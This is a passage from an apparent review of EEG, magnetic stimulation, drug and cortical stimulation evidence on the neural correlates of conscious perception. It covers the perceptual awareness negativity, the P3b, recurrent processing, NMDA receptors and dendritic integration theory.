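The voltage on any one trial mostly reflects things other than the stimulus. Researchers line up many trials by the moment the stimulus appeared and average them, so that unrelated fluctuations largely cancel out. They compute an awareness negativity by separately averaging the trials on which people did and did not perceive the stimulus, then subtracting the second average from the first at each moment.

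Suppose that 200 milliseconds after a faint pattern appears, the voltage at the back of the head averages 3 microvolts (millionths of a volt) when people see the pattern and 4.5 when they miss it. The difference is −1.5 microvolts, which counts as a negativity even though both averages are positive. On a single trial, random fluctuations of about 10 microvolts would hide a difference that small. Averaging 400 trials of each kind reduces the fluctuations in each average to about 0.5 microvolts.

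The same average difference could come from a small change on every perceived trial or a large change on a few of them. Dembski, Koch and Pitts (2021) list this as an open question in *Perceptual awareness negativity*, and also ask whether the signal marks the start of an experience or lasts throughout it.

### Vision, hearing and touch

Dembski, Koch and Pitts argue that perceived sights, sounds and touches all evoke the same kind of signal, which they call the perceptual awareness negativity. They averaged its timing over 16 studies of vision, nine of hearing and five of touch:

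| Sense | Time window | Average peak | Where on the scalp it is largest | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 170–290 ms | 230 ms | Back of the head | Occipital and lower temporal cortex |
| Hearing | 130–230 ms | 180 ms | Front and centre | Auditory cortex and its surroundings |
| Touch | 125–180 ms | 140 ms | Front and centre | Primary and secondary somatosensory cortex |

A signal that is largest at the front of the scalp can come from outside the frontal lobes. The direction in which voltage spreads through the head depends on how the active neurons are oriented, so auditory cortex, which is low on the side of the brain, can produce its largest signal near the top of the head. The sources in the table are estimates from scalp recordings, supplemented by brain scans.

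The visual negativity is strongest over the hemisphere opposite the stimulus, as expected if it comes from cortex that maps the visual field. Dembski and colleagues use this to explain why five of six studies that reported no visual negativity had missed it. In those five, the stimulus appeared on one side of the screen, but the researchers pooled electrodes from both hemispheres, which dilutes a difference that exists mainly in one. Later experiments copied the procedures of two of these studies, took the side into account and found the negativity.

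The one hearing study where the signal failed is harder to interpret. People listened for a tone that repeated once among many other tones, and the negativity followed the second tone but not the first. Dembski and colleagues reply that nobody could recognise the target until the second tone had played. Their reply is reasonable, but it suggests that the auditory signal may sometimes mark the moment when people pick a pattern out of a background, even though they may already have heard the first tone.

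When damage to the right hemisphere causes neglect, leaving patients unable to perceive stimuli on their left, the negativities for all three senses are missing or much weaker, and they return as the neglect improves. But neglect is usually considered a disorder of attention, so this evidence cannot show whether the signals depend on awareness or attention.

Dembski and colleagues require any candidate for the neural correlate of consciousness to be present whenever people perceive the stimulus and absent whenever they do not. A few good experiments that find one without the other can therefore rule out a candidate, however many studies find the two together. Dembski and colleagues reject the mismatch negativity, a response to unexpected sounds, because it also occurs in sleep and in some comatose patients, but they think the awareness negativities meet the requirement.

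### Faces that half the viewers missed

Many of these experiments asked for a report on every trial. Shafto and Pitts (2015), in *Neural Signatures of Conscious Face Perception in an Inattentional Blindness Paradigm*, avoided this by giving participants another task. Participants watched a screen full of short line segments that kept changing position. On half the trials, some segments formed a face in the centre for 300 milliseconds, and on the other half they formed no recognizable shape. Twelve green dots rotated over the lines, and participants had to press a button whenever a dot became brighter.

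After 12 minutes, the researchers asked participants what they had noticed in the lines. Of the 30 participants analysed, 15 had noticed the faces and 15 gave no sign of noticing them, although hundreds had appeared in the middle of their view. The questionnaire also showed objects that had never appeared, such as a violin, and nobody was confident of having seen those. Participants then repeated the dot task. The questions had alerted them to the faces, and this time everyone was very confident afterwards of having seen them. In a third phase, they ignored the dots and looked for faces with a missing eye, nose or mouth.

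Within each phase, Shafto and Pitts subtracted the response to random lines from the response to complete faces. They compared these differences across phases instead of the raw responses, which might have changed as people became tired or used to the display.

The visual negativity, here at about 260 to 300 milliseconds, was absent while people were blind to the faces and present once they saw them, even though the faces were still irrelevant to the dot task. The P3b appeared only in the third phase. The N170, a slightly earlier wave associated with faces, was also absent when people did not notice the faces, although the researchers had expected it to appear. Their brains still had some information about the faces. *New evidence and challenges in ERP and MEG correlates of consciousness* (Filimonov, Koivisto and Revonsuo, 2026) describes a later analysis in which a computer program could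 detect faces better than chance on inattentionally blind trials.

An earlier version of the experiment used squares instead of faces. In *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* (2014), Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard recall that a negative brain response at about 160 to 220 milliseconds appeared even in people who had not noticed the squares. They attribute it to unconscious processing of contours. The visual awareness negativity followed at 200 to 300 milliseconds, only in people who had noticed the squares.

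These results favour local theories on where and when awareness arises, but they create a problem for Lamme. The squares and faces were unmasked but unattended, and he holds that people experience such stimuli even when they cannot report them. If the visual awareness negativity marks experience, the people who missed the squares and faces did not experience them. Lamme could say that the earlier contour signal marks experience instead, but then the later negativity, which has far more evidence, would mark something else.

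Pitts and colleagues describe their goal as finding the correlates of access consciousness and, like Dehaene, call processing that people cannot report "pre-conscious". Their experiments separate perceiving something from using it in a task, but they do not separate experience from the ability to report it, because the people who counted as aware could all have said what they saw.

### What happens to the P3b without a report

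Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020), in *Distinguishing the Neural Correlates of Perceptual Awareness and Postperceptual Processing*, chose masking because workspace theorists had based much of their case on it. They adapted one of Dehaene's experiments. Each trial showed a line drawing of an animal or object for 33 milliseconds, two masks for 100 milliseconds each and two blanks for 200 milliseconds each. The drawing was visible when the blanks came directly before and after it, and invisible when the masks did. The two kinds of trial therefore differed only in the order of these elements.

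On half the trials, another blank replaced the drawing. The researchers subtracted the response to these trials to remove the activity that the masks caused.

The no-report part came first, when participants had no reason to think the drawings mattered. They counted large green circles, which appeared in about one trial in ten, and gave the total after each block of 64 trials. In a surprise memory test afterwards, they remembered 86% of the visible drawings, but claimed to remember 4% of the masked ones and 3% of drawings that had never appeared. In the second part, they pressed a button after every trial to say whether they had seen an animal, an object or nothing. They identified 98% of the visible drawings and reported seeing nothing on more than 99% of the masked trials.

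The table gives the average voltage in microvolts between 300 and 600 milliseconds, at nine electrodes where the P3b is usually largest:

| Task | Visible drawings | Masked drawings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report after every trial | 7.98 | −0.43 | 8.41 |
| Count green circles | −0.39 | 0.11 | −0.50 |

The P3b was large when people had to report the drawings and undetectable when they did not. Early visual responses to the drawings appeared in both cases.

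The researchers had to infer from memory that people saw the drawings in the first part, which is a weakness because each drawing appeared many times and someone could remember it after noticing it only once. Cohen and colleagues also excluded five people with poor memory results, which makes it more likely that the other 20 had seen the drawings but also raises the 86% figure. Still, people who remembered most of the drawings but almost none of the masked ones probably saw many of the drawings during the task.

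People counting circles might still have seen the drawings less clearly. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, found that participants in their own no-report condition did see less clearly. In a second experiment, however, seeing less clearly did not change the size of the P3b, so this is unlikely to be the only reason the P3b disappears.

Merely postponing the report has a smaller effect. Ye and Lyu (2019), in *Later Positivity Reflects Post-perceptual Processes*, compared immediate with delayed reports of whether a stimulus had appeared. The delay left the visual negativity unchanged and affected the late positivity only between 650 and 850 milliseconds. The earlier part of the late positivity could be expected to survive, because people who answer later still have to remember what they saw.

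Dembski and colleagues count more than a dozen studies in which people perceived a stimulus without producing a P3b. In an experiment on touch, the P3b tracked awareness when people had to say whether they had felt a pulse, but not when they had to judge whether the pulse matched a visual signal. The second task made feeling a pulse and feeling nothing equally relevant. In another study, 10 of 11 minimally conscious patients had no detectable P3b. The patient results are less decisive because brain damage can itself alter the signal. Together with the experiments on healthy people, though, they make it very hard to maintain that every conscious percept comes with a P3b.

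This does not refute global workspace theory, as Cohen and colleagues stress. The P3b was only one proposed sign of global broadcast, and a broadcast that isn't needed for a task could be too brief or too weak to produce a large scalp voltage. Cohen's no-report data also contained a frontal and central difference from about 300 to 500 milliseconds, which is relevant to the later dispute over whether a second stage must follow the local one. But workspace theorists can no longer rely on the P3b, which had been their main late scalp signal.

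### Both senses in the same people

The averages in Dembski's comparison of the senses come from different people, stimuli and tasks. At the University of Turku in Finland, Filimonov and others (2022) measured vision and hearing in the same people, using stimuli that combined a sight with a sound. They found a separate awareness negativity for each sense. The early part of the late positivity was specific to each sense, and the later part was common to both.

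A local theorist would expect this sequence if experience arises separately in each sense and more general processing follows. A workspace theorist would expect it too, because information has to be selected in one sensory system before other systems can share it. The result mainly shows that a late signal is not necessarily general.

Filimonov and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Ciupińska and others that compared vision and hearing directly. The visual negativity started earlier than the auditory one, the reverse of the order we might expect from Dembski's averages, so the timing probably depends heavily on the stimuli and the task. People with a large or early visual negativity did not tend to have a large or early auditory one. This missing correlation gives no support to the idea that the two signals belong to one family, but it does not rule out a common mechanism, because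 the signals come from different patches of cortex at different angles to the scalp.

Activity in sensory cortex can also reflect perception in another sense. In a 2020 study by Sanchez and others, a computer program trained to distinguish perceived from unperceived trials in one sense could also do so in a different sense, using brain activity from more than 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. The researchers could also tell from late activity in the cortex of one sense whether people had perceived a stimulus in another. Local theorists would therefore sometimes be wrong to treat any difference in auditory cortex as a sign of hearing, because the early timing of the activity matters as much as its location.

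### Awareness or attention

Pitts and colleagues found the visual negativity for stimuli that people saw but did not need for their task, but left open whether it reflects awareness or attention to the object. People who suddenly notice a face are likely to give it some attention, even when their task is to watch green dots.

Shafto and Pitts's data are evidence against a large shift of attention, because participants detected the brighter dots just as well after they had begun to see the faces as before. But the task may not have used all of their attention, and some of what was left might have gone to the faces.

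Doradzińska and Bola published the most direct challenge in 2024, in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*. They examined responses to masked emotional and neutral faces, and distinguished faces that attract attention because they stand out by themselves, as fearful faces tend to, from faces that attract it because they matter for the task. The visual negativity depended on both kinds of attention. When a face was irrelevant to the task, the early part of the negativity, from 140 to 200 milliseconds, was absent. The later part, from 200 to 300 milliseconds, was still present, but attention affected its size.

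Filimonov and colleagues reply that at least seven studies from the same years, most of which used no-report tasks or inattentional blindness, found no effect of task relevance on the negativity. They suggest that emotional faces may be a special case, but admit that this cannot be the full explanation, since some of those studies also used faces. Doradzińska and Bola concede that masking might have influenced their result, but criticise experiments that use the attentional blink because it makes people miss things by manipulating attention.

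The two sides also read some of the same data differently. Doradzińska and Bola point out that in several studies that reported no effect of attention, the task did change the voltage in the relevant time window. An invented example, in microvolts, shows how both descriptions can be true:

| Stimulus | Seen | Missed | Seen minus missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the task | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Irrelevant | −3 | −1 | −2 |

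Relevance makes every voltage more negative by 2 microvolts, but this shift cancels in the subtraction, so the awareness negativity stays the same. Filimonov and colleagues would say that a separate attention signal overlaps with the awareness signal in time. This is a reasonable reading of such data, but it cannot explain Doradzińska and Bola's result, in which the difference between seen and missed faces itself changed.

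In one experiment by Qiu and others, the visual negativity emerged before the N2pc, a signal that researchers use to detect shifts of attention to one side of space. The negativity is therefore unlikely to begin only because people have turned their attention to something they have just seen. Attention already on the object may still have contributed to it, and an older study had found that the negativity depends on spatial attention.

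Task relevance alone probably does not produce the visual negativity, because the signal often occurs even when the stimulus is irrelevant to the task. Nobody has shown that it can occur without any attention. This matters more for Lamme than for other local theorists, because his theory requires that people can experience stimuli that attention does not select. Malach could accept that attention often helps an area to ignite and still hold that the ignition is what people experience.

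### Awareness or a stronger signal

The negativity might also reflect how strongly the stimulus drives sensory cortex. Showing the same faint stimulus on every trial does not rule this out, because the brain's state varies between trials. Several studies in the 2026 review found that people were more likely to perceive a stimulus when alpha waves, rhythmic activity at about ten cycles per second, were weaker just before it appeared. If weaker alpha waves let a stronger signal through, the negativity might tend to accompany awareness only because it is a prerequisite for it.

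Cohen et al. (2024) tested something close to this by varying the delay between a picture and its mask. To count as a marker of awareness, a signal had to follow people's reports, staying about the same at delays of 17 and 33 milliseconds and changing between 33 and 50. The visual negativity did not clearly do this. Filimonov and colleagues note that the published recordings show a clear difference between the shortest delay and all the longer ones, and conclude that the negativity was present but varied little with visibility. This difference also fits the objection, because if a signal grows at shorter delays than reported awareness does, it looks more like a measure of the stimulus.

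Their better reply is that participants did not rate how clearly they saw each picture, so some of the change may have been in experiences that their reports did not capture. In experiments that collected such ratings, the negativity grew gradually with visibility. But this fits poorly with a theory of local ignition, which predicts a jump, unless the response on each trial is all-or-none and only the average across trials looks gradual.

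The best evidence against the objection comes from hearing. Dembski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people sometimes reported hearing snatches of speech in pure noise. The auditory negativity appeared on those trials, although there was no speech to produce a strong signal. Chance fluctuations in the noise might still have driven auditory cortex as speech does, but even then the negativity would have followed what people heard rather than what the experimenters played.

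### The count in 2026

The 2026 review covers studies of vision published between 2020 and July 2025. Of the 53 that qualified, 49 found the visual awareness negativity, three reported it absent, and Cohen et al. (2024) was inconclusive. The three negative results have plausible explanations. For instance, one study classed people as unaware when they had seen a face but not its expression, so both the "aware" and "unaware" trials included some awareness of a face.

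No study found a late positivity that depended on awareness alone. The late positivity also varied with the task, accuracy, attention, emotion and how often people had to report. Filimonov and colleagues conclude that the visual negativity is the most reliable correlate of visual awareness, and that recurrent processing theory best explains the results.

The count, though impressive, does not measure how large or consistent the effect is. In more than half of the studies, researchers chose time windows or electrodes based on earlier research. This guards against searching the data for a convenient result, but it also makes it easier to keep finding the signal where people expect it. Only seven studies used a no-report design. The review included only studies that mentioned one of the two signals, so it could have missed experiments that tested for something else.

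Some newer findings bear on whether the negativity lasts as long as the experience. Hense and others (2024) showed people face patterns made of lines for up to a second. The negativity lasted as long as the pattern did, and no late positivity appeared. In another experiment, a picture shown for 4.4 milliseconds without a mask also produced the negativity, which could last as little as 30 milliseconds. Filimonov and colleagues suggest that the negativity reflects how long people experience the stimulus. To test this, researchers would have to separate the duration of the experience from the duration of the picture, for example with pictures that fade from awareness while they are still on the screen.

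The source of the visual signal is also less certain than the label "sensory" implies. Most studies place it in occipital and lower temporal cortex, often in the lateral occipital cortex, where Fisch found the bursts. But when Dellert and others (2021) combined EEG with brain scans, the negativity correlated with activity in the right fusiform gyrus, which processes faces, and in the inferior frontal gyrus. Another study found that the negativity varied with heartbeat and breathing. Researchers who use its size as a direct measure of experience would have to rule out these influences.

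Workspace theorists can treat the visual negativity as a step towards broadcast, so Filimonov and colleagues go too far when they describe it as either incompatible with global workspace theory or outside its scope.

### Which inputs produce the auditory signal

Local theorists usually take the awareness negativities as signs of recurrent processing because these signals come after the feedforward sweep. Timing alone is weak evidence, since a slow feedforward signal could also arrive late. In *Laminar Specificity of the Auditory Perceptual Awareness Negativity*, Fernandez Pujol, Blundon and Dykstra (2023) used a computer model of a small column of cortex to find what kind of input could produce the auditory awareness negativity.

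Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, extend long branches through its layers towards the surface. In the model, feedforward input from the thalamus excites these neurons near their cell bodies and usually drives current up the branches. Feedback from other cortical areas and input from a different part of the thalamus arrive at the ends of the branches in the upper layers and drive current down. Currents that flow at the same time in thousands of neurons produce the fields that researchers measure outside the head, so the direction of a signal is a clue to which input produced it.

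The researchers fitted the model to magnetic recordings from people who listened for repeating tones among many others and often missed them. Fitting the responses to missed tones required a feedforward input at 47 milliseconds and an upper-layer input at 84 milliseconds. For heard tones, the researchers kept both inputs and added a second, longer upper-layer input at 169 milliseconds. This added input reproduced the auditory negativity and made the model's pyramidal neurons in layer 5, one of the deeper layers, fire in bursts.

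They also tried three alternatives. The table gives the error of each model, and lower numbers mean a closer fit:

| Model | Inputs for missed tones | What heard tones add | Error, missed | Error, heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Feedforward, then upper-layer | A second upper-layer input | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Inhibition | Feedforward, then upper-layer | A second feedforward input that mainly inhibits | 1.41 | 0.80 |
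| Two-step | Feedforward | An upper-layer input | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Three-step | Feedforward | An upper-layer input, then a second feedforward input | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The inhibition model is the important rival because it produces the negativity without late feedback. However, it fits less well and stops the layer 5 neurons from firing at all. Fernandez Pujol and colleagues reject it partly because experiments show that the firing of these neurons helps mice detect touch. But human pyramidal neurons have longer branches whose ends are less closely coupled to the cell body, so this finding may not apply to humans.

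For heard tones, the preferred model and the two simpler ones fit the recordings almost equally well. But the simpler models leave out a negativity at about 100 milliseconds that occurs for both heard and missed tones, which is a good reason to prefer the fuller model. The fuller model supports the view that late feedback to auditory cortex accompanies hearing, but it cannot prove this because the researchers adjusted the inputs until the output matched the recordings.

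If they are right, Lamme's contrast between feedforward and recurrent processing needs refining. In the preferred model, missed tones also evoke an upper-layer input, at 84 milliseconds. If that input is feedback, then some feedback reaches auditory cortex whether or not people hear the tone, and only the later, longer input distinguishes heard tones from missed ones. A local theorist would have to say how much recurrence is enough for awareness, or what the later input adds.

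The model also does not distinguish between sources of input to the upper layers. The input at 169 milliseconds could come from a neighbouring auditory area, from the thalamus or from somewhere as distant as the frontal lobes. A local theory predicts that hearing would survive the loss of the frontal input as long as the local loops kept working. Researchers can test this only by interfering with particular connections.

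## 2011 to 2025: interfering with feedback and with single cortical areas

A signal can accompany an experience without helping to produce it. To find out whether recurrent processing helps produce experience, researchers have to block it and see whether the experience disappears, or trigger it and see whether one begins. They have tried to block feedback with magnetic pulses and drugs, and have studied what patients experience when surgeons stimulate a single cortical area or when damage destroys one.

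*Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* explains a limit of blocking cortical activity. If a pulse over early visual cortex abolishes a percept, activity there cannot be merely a consequence of seeing, but it could still be a prerequisite for the experience rather than part of it.

### Magnetic pulses at feedforward and recurrent times

A magnetic pulse applied to the back of the head about 90 milliseconds after a picture appears can hide the picture much as a visual mask does, according to *Behavior in Oblivion*. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness* (Tapia and Beck, 2014) compares magnetic pulses and masks, and reviews proposals that each can disrupt either feedforward or feedback signals, depending on when it is applied.

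Pascual-Leone and Walsh had used this timing to disrupt a moving phosphene. *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* describes a similar experiment with real motion. Pulses disrupted people's perception of the motion at first only over early visual cortex, slightly later only over V5, and later still only over early visual cortex again. We would expect this order if the signal travels to V5 and has to return to early visual cortex.

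Allen, Viola and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* (2020). They registered their hypotheses in advance and tested 50 people for 1,920 trials each. On half the trials, an arrow pointing left or right appeared for 20 milliseconds in flickering visual noise. The other trials contained a different shape or only noise. Participants then said whether they had consciously seen the arrow, whether they had seen anything at all, and which way the arrow pointed, guessing if necessary.

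Every trial with real stimulation included a pulse 110 milliseconds after the arrow appeared, which the researchers expected to suppress awareness. Most also included a second pulse, either early, at 30 or 70 milliseconds, to disrupt the feedforward sweep, or late, at 150 or 190 milliseconds, to disrupt recurrent processing. In control blocks, the researchers turned the coil so that very little of the magnetic field entered the head.

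The pulse at 110 milliseconds lowered people's detection score by 0.08 from a baseline of about 0.5. When they said they had seen nothing, they still got the arrow's direction right 65% of the time, though this was about nine percentage points lower than in the control blocks. The table shows how the second pulse changed the results:

| Measure | How the researchers calculated it | Early compared with late second pulse |
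|---|---|---|
| Conscious detection | Rate of correct reports minus rate of false alarms | Early pulses lowered it by 0.06 more |
| Unseen discrimination | Accuracy about direction when people denied seeing anything | Early pulses lowered it by 3 percentage points more, but the evidence was weak |
| Experience without access | Share of arrow trials on which people reported the arrow but got its direction wrong | No clear difference |
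| Willingness to report | Tendency to report an arrow whether or not there was one | Slightly higher after late pulses |

The evidence on unseen discrimination was stronger when the researchers compared only the earliest and latest pulses. A pulse at 30 milliseconds lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points more than one at 190 milliseconds.

Allen and colleagues thought their result for conscious detection counted against Lamme's theory. They reasoned that if seeing depends on recurrent processing, late pulses should impair it more than early ones, but the early pulses had the larger effect. They suggested that early processing supports perception, whether or not people report it, while later recurrent processing may influence the decision to report.

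A defender of Lamme can answer that an early pulse degrades the input to later recurrent processing, so it can impair seeing even if the experience depends on that later processing. Allen and colleagues anticipate this reply, but find it hard to maintain a distinction between activity that enables consciousness and activity that constitutes it. Yet everyone in this debate needs that distinction, because cutting the optic nerve would abolish sight more thoroughly than any of these pulses, and nobody concludes from this that visual experience happens in the optic nerve.

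The design also makes it difficult to isolate recurrent processing. The figure-ground signal in monkeys' V1 appears at about 100 to 120 milliseconds, and every stimulation trial included a pulse at 110. By 150 milliseconds, the important exchange between areas may already have happened. But this reply is limited, because people could still detect the arrow fairly well after the pulse at 110 milliseconds. If seeing depends on recurrence, much of the recurrence must have survived that pulse. The later pulses could have disrupted what remained, but they reduced detection little further.

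Other laboratories have also had mixed results. Hurme and others (2017) found that early processing in V1 was necessary for both conscious and unconscious vision, while late processing was necessary only for conscious vision, as Lamme would predict. But in their 2019 experiment on motion, both conscious and unconscious perception required V1 activity during the feedforward sweep and during early feedback.

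The other two measures add little. Allen and colleagues based their measure of experience without access on Block's reading of Sperling's experiment, but someone who sees a blurred arrow and misjudges its direction may not have experienced the direction. People also became slightly more willing to report seeing an arrow, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. If the effect is real, it is awkward for Lamme, because disrupting the activity that produces experience should make people report fewer arrows. But people may have mistaken phosphenes from the pulses for something on the screen.

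### Why NMDA receptors might carry feedback

Magnetic pulses briefly disrupt all activity in a patch of cortex, including any feedforward signals still arriving. A drug that acted only on the synapses used by feedback would be a cleaner test, and researchers have focused on NMDA receptors as a possible target.

Excitatory neurons in the cortex mostly communicate by releasing glutamate, which opens channels in the receiving neuron. In an NMDA receptor, a magnesium ion blocks the channel until other input, usually through the faster AMPA receptors, has excited the neuron. Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2013) explain why this suits feedback in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception*. A signal that arrives through NMDA receptors has little effect on a silent neuron but can amplify the response of one that the feedforward sweep is already driving.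 In the figure-ground experiments, for example, feedback could strengthen the response to lines in the square without making neurons respond where there are no lines. The current through NMDA receptors also takes about 100 milliseconds to fade, which is slow enough to help hold a signal between rounds of a loop.

Self, Kooijmans and colleagues tested this by applying drugs directly to V1 in monkeys (*Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1*, 2012). Drugs that blocked NMDA receptors reduced the extra response to a figure. A drug that blocked AMPA receptors weakened the first response but did not reduce the extra response. The monkeys could still find the figures, but the drugs reached only a small part of V1 and the figures were easy to see.

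Blocking NMDA receptors does not stop all feedback, though. Attention makes V1 neurons fire more, which researchers usually attribute to feedback from higher areas. *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1* reports that this increase did not depend on NMDA receptors, contrary to the team's expectation. The receptors instead affected how variable the neurons' responses were. Blocking them can also affect more than feedback, because they take part in other processes, including learning.

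### Ketamine and memantine

Meuwese and colleagues, including Lamme, gave people ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, at a dose too low to anaesthetise them. Participants first received 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, then a continuous infusion of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per hour. In a separate session they received saline. The analysis included 16 people.

On each trial, participants named a letter in the centre of the screen and judged whether three slanted lines among many horizontal ones formed a row or a column. A mask followed after 66 to 467 milliseconds. Telling a row from a column requires the brain to relate several lines to each other, so the researchers expected ketamine to impair this task more than naming the letter.

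Ketamine impaired performance on both the lines and the letters. Partial eta squared measures effect size on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing a drug's effect with the variation that remains unexplained. Calculated from the published test statistics, it was about 0.53 for the lines and 0.48 for the letters. Performance on the lines did fall more in a direct comparison, as the researchers had predicted, but the drug clearly had effects beyond grouping. Participants also felt more sedated on ketamine. The most sedated people did not do reliably worse, but a sample of 16 can easily miss such a relationship.

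*NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Distorts Object Recognition* (2016) gives better evidence about where ketamine acts. The study used Mooney images, photographs reduced to black and white patches that people often cannot recognise until they have seen the original. Seeing the original made the pattern of brain activity evoked by the Mooney image more like the pattern evoked by the original, both in early visual cortex and in part of the lateral occipital cortex. Ketamine distorted this change only in early visual cortex, as expected if it interferes with feedback from higher areas. The result fits the idea that knowledge alters early visual activity through feedback, but it does not show that experience depends on the altered activity.

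In 2025 the Amsterdam group published two experiments with memantine, another drug that blocks NMDA receptors but has fewer side effects. In *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave 29 men 20 milligrams of memantine in one session and a placebo in another, and tested them four hours later, when the drug's level in the blood peaked. The stimuli were the illusory triangles from *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*. The experiment again used a computer program to predict from electrical activity at the scalp whether the illusion was present.

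The program did better at this after people took memantine, although Noorman and colleagues had expected the drug to make it harder by weakening feedback. The improvement for the first target in each stream was about 0.8 standard deviations of the difference between sessions. For the second target, it was about 0.5 and was reliable only when the target was unmasked and came late enough to avoid the attentional blink. In a second experiment, with 27 new people, the improvement was about 0.6 for unmasked illusions that people had to judge. The program did no better at detecting simple contrast, which Noorman and colleagues used as a marker of the feedforward sweep.

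People became no better at detecting the illusion, possibly because they had little room to improve. They found the unmasked triangles easy and the masked ones in the first experiment close to impossible. The program could have improved even if the signal grew no stronger, for example if the signal varied less from trial to trial. Suppose the signal averages one unit higher when the illusion is present, with a standard deviation of one unit across trials. The best possible cut-off then classifies about 69% of trials correctly. If the standard deviation falls to 0.8, this rises to about 73%.

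Noorman and colleagues consider one such explanation, that memantine may act strongly on NMDA receptors outside the synapses of inhibitory neurons, which could raise levels of the chemical messenger acetylcholine and make neurons' responses less variable. A reviewer of *NMDA receptor antagonist memantine selectively affects recurrent processing during perceptual inference*, an earlier version of the paper, suggested that the drug might have affected learning, but Noorman and colleagues found no sign of this in people's performance over the experiments.

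*The role of recurrent processing and NMDA receptor functioning* (2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, calls the findings "robust evidence" that human conscious perception depends on recurrent processing, and that this relies on NMDA receptors. The drug did affect activity related to the illusion more than activity related to contrast, and the second experiment repeated the surprising result. But the thesis's conclusion is too strong, because a local theory predicts that blocking feedback will abolish both the marker and the experience, and in these experiments the marker became clearer while what people could detect stayed the same.

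The thesis also says that memantine affected only fully conscious stimuli. The published paper is more cautious. It found no reliable difference between the drug's effects with and without attention, and masking left so little information about the illusion that a further effect of the drug would have been hard to detect.

### Feedback and feedforward signals in one neuron

Dendritic integration theory focuses on what happens inside the neurons that receive feedback, rather than on loops between areas. It concerns layer 5 pyramidal neurons, which fired in bursts in the model of the auditory awareness negativity. As in that model, feedforward signals mostly arrive near the cell body, while feedback arrives near the top of the cell's long branch. This fits the anatomy that *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* describes, in which feedback connections are dense in the outermost layer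 of the cortex and feedforward connections bypass it. *Apical amplification* adds that each end of the cell can start its own kind of electrical signal.

Feedback alone arrives too far from the cell body to have much direct effect on it. But when feedforward input makes the cell fire, the electrical pulse also travels back up the branch. If feedback arrives there at about the same time, the two can trigger a longer electrical event called a calcium spike. *The laminar integration of sensory inputs with feedback signals in human cortex* reports that this can turn a single pulse from the cell into a burst of two to four within 10 milliseconds. Feedback could strengthen a V1 neuron's response to a figure in this way.

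Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, propose that both what a person experiences and whether she is conscious at all depend on these layer 5 neurons. The neurons send signals to other parts of the cortex and to the thalamus, so they connect loops within the cortex to loops that pass through the thalamus. Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru, in *Dendritic Integration Theory*, give the thalamus a central role because it can modulate how these cells work. On this theory, a content becomes conscious when the two ends of the cells processing it work together.

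Much of the evidence comes from studies of anaesthesia. Closer To Truth's *dendritic integration theory* describes experiments in which general anaesthesia disrupted communication between the upper branches and the cell body without silencing the whole brain. This could explain why a stimulus can still activate the cortex of an unconscious animal. But anaesthetics have many other effects, and a mechanism that distinguishes waking from anaesthesia may not be what determines whether an awake person sees a faint face. Most work on calcium spikes has been in rodents and may not apply to humans.

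Fernandez Pujol and colleagues say that the theory's mechanism could underlie both recurrent processing theory and global workspace theory, since the feedback could come from a nearby sensory area or from the frontal lobes. *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* shows that a short loop can use this mechanism. In mice, feedback to V1 from a neighbouring visual area, similar to V2 in monkeys, engaged the active properties of these upper branches.

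For a local theorist, this is a plausible way to make recurrent signals stronger than feedforward ones. It also creates a difficulty, because a burst affects the areas that receive it more than a single pulse does, so the mechanism that amplifies a content in sensory cortex would also help to broadcast it.

### Stimulating or losing a single area

Before removing tissue to treat epilepsy, surgeons often activate individual areas of cortex by passing small currents through implanted electrodes. The patient is awake and can describe any effects, which helps the surgeons find out what each area does. Stimulating early visual cortex often makes patients see flashes of light. Schalk and colleagues (2017) stimulated face-selective sites in one patient, who then saw parts of faces on objects that had none. Stimulating a nearby colour-selective site made him see rainbow colours.

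Omri Raccah, Ned Block and Kieran Fox (2021) reviewed the results of stimulating prefrontal cortex. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, often changed what patients experienced, producing reports of emotions, smells and sometimes visual hallucinations. Stimulating the front and outer parts of prefrontal cortex, which global workspace theory emphasises, seldom produced anything that patients could report, and the effects that did occur had no clear relation to the patient's surroundings. Raccah, Block and Fox argued that if these areas helped make perception conscious, stimulating them should have altered what patients were perceiving at the time.

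This contrast favours a local theory, but the arrangement of neurons could also explain it. In visual cortex, neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things, so a current that excites all of them can produce a recognisable flash or face. If neurons for many different contents are mixed together in prefrontal cortex, the same current would excite a mixture that corresponds to no particular content. A workspace spread over many areas might also withstand interference at one of them. But the more interference it can withstand without any change in experience, the harder the workspace theory is to test by stimulation.

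The patients' reports also show that the effects of stimulation spread beyond sensory cortex, since a patient who said he saw a face had to use information from face cortex in speech. The experience may have arisen in face cortex, or only after the activity had spread. Both theories allow stimulation of face cortex to determine what the patient sees. The absence of phosphenes in GY's damaged hemisphere suggests that activity in a specialised area is not always enough to produce experience.

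Damage to a single area can remove a single kind of experience, such as colour or motion. In 1983, Josef Zihl and colleagues described a patient who had lost most of her ability to see motion after damage to both sides of her brain. She found it hard to pour tea because the liquid looked frozen. Such selective losses suggest that each area contributes something to experience that no other part of the brain can easily replace. But not every selective loss is a loss of experience. LH, for example, still saw faces after his accident but could not tell whose they were.

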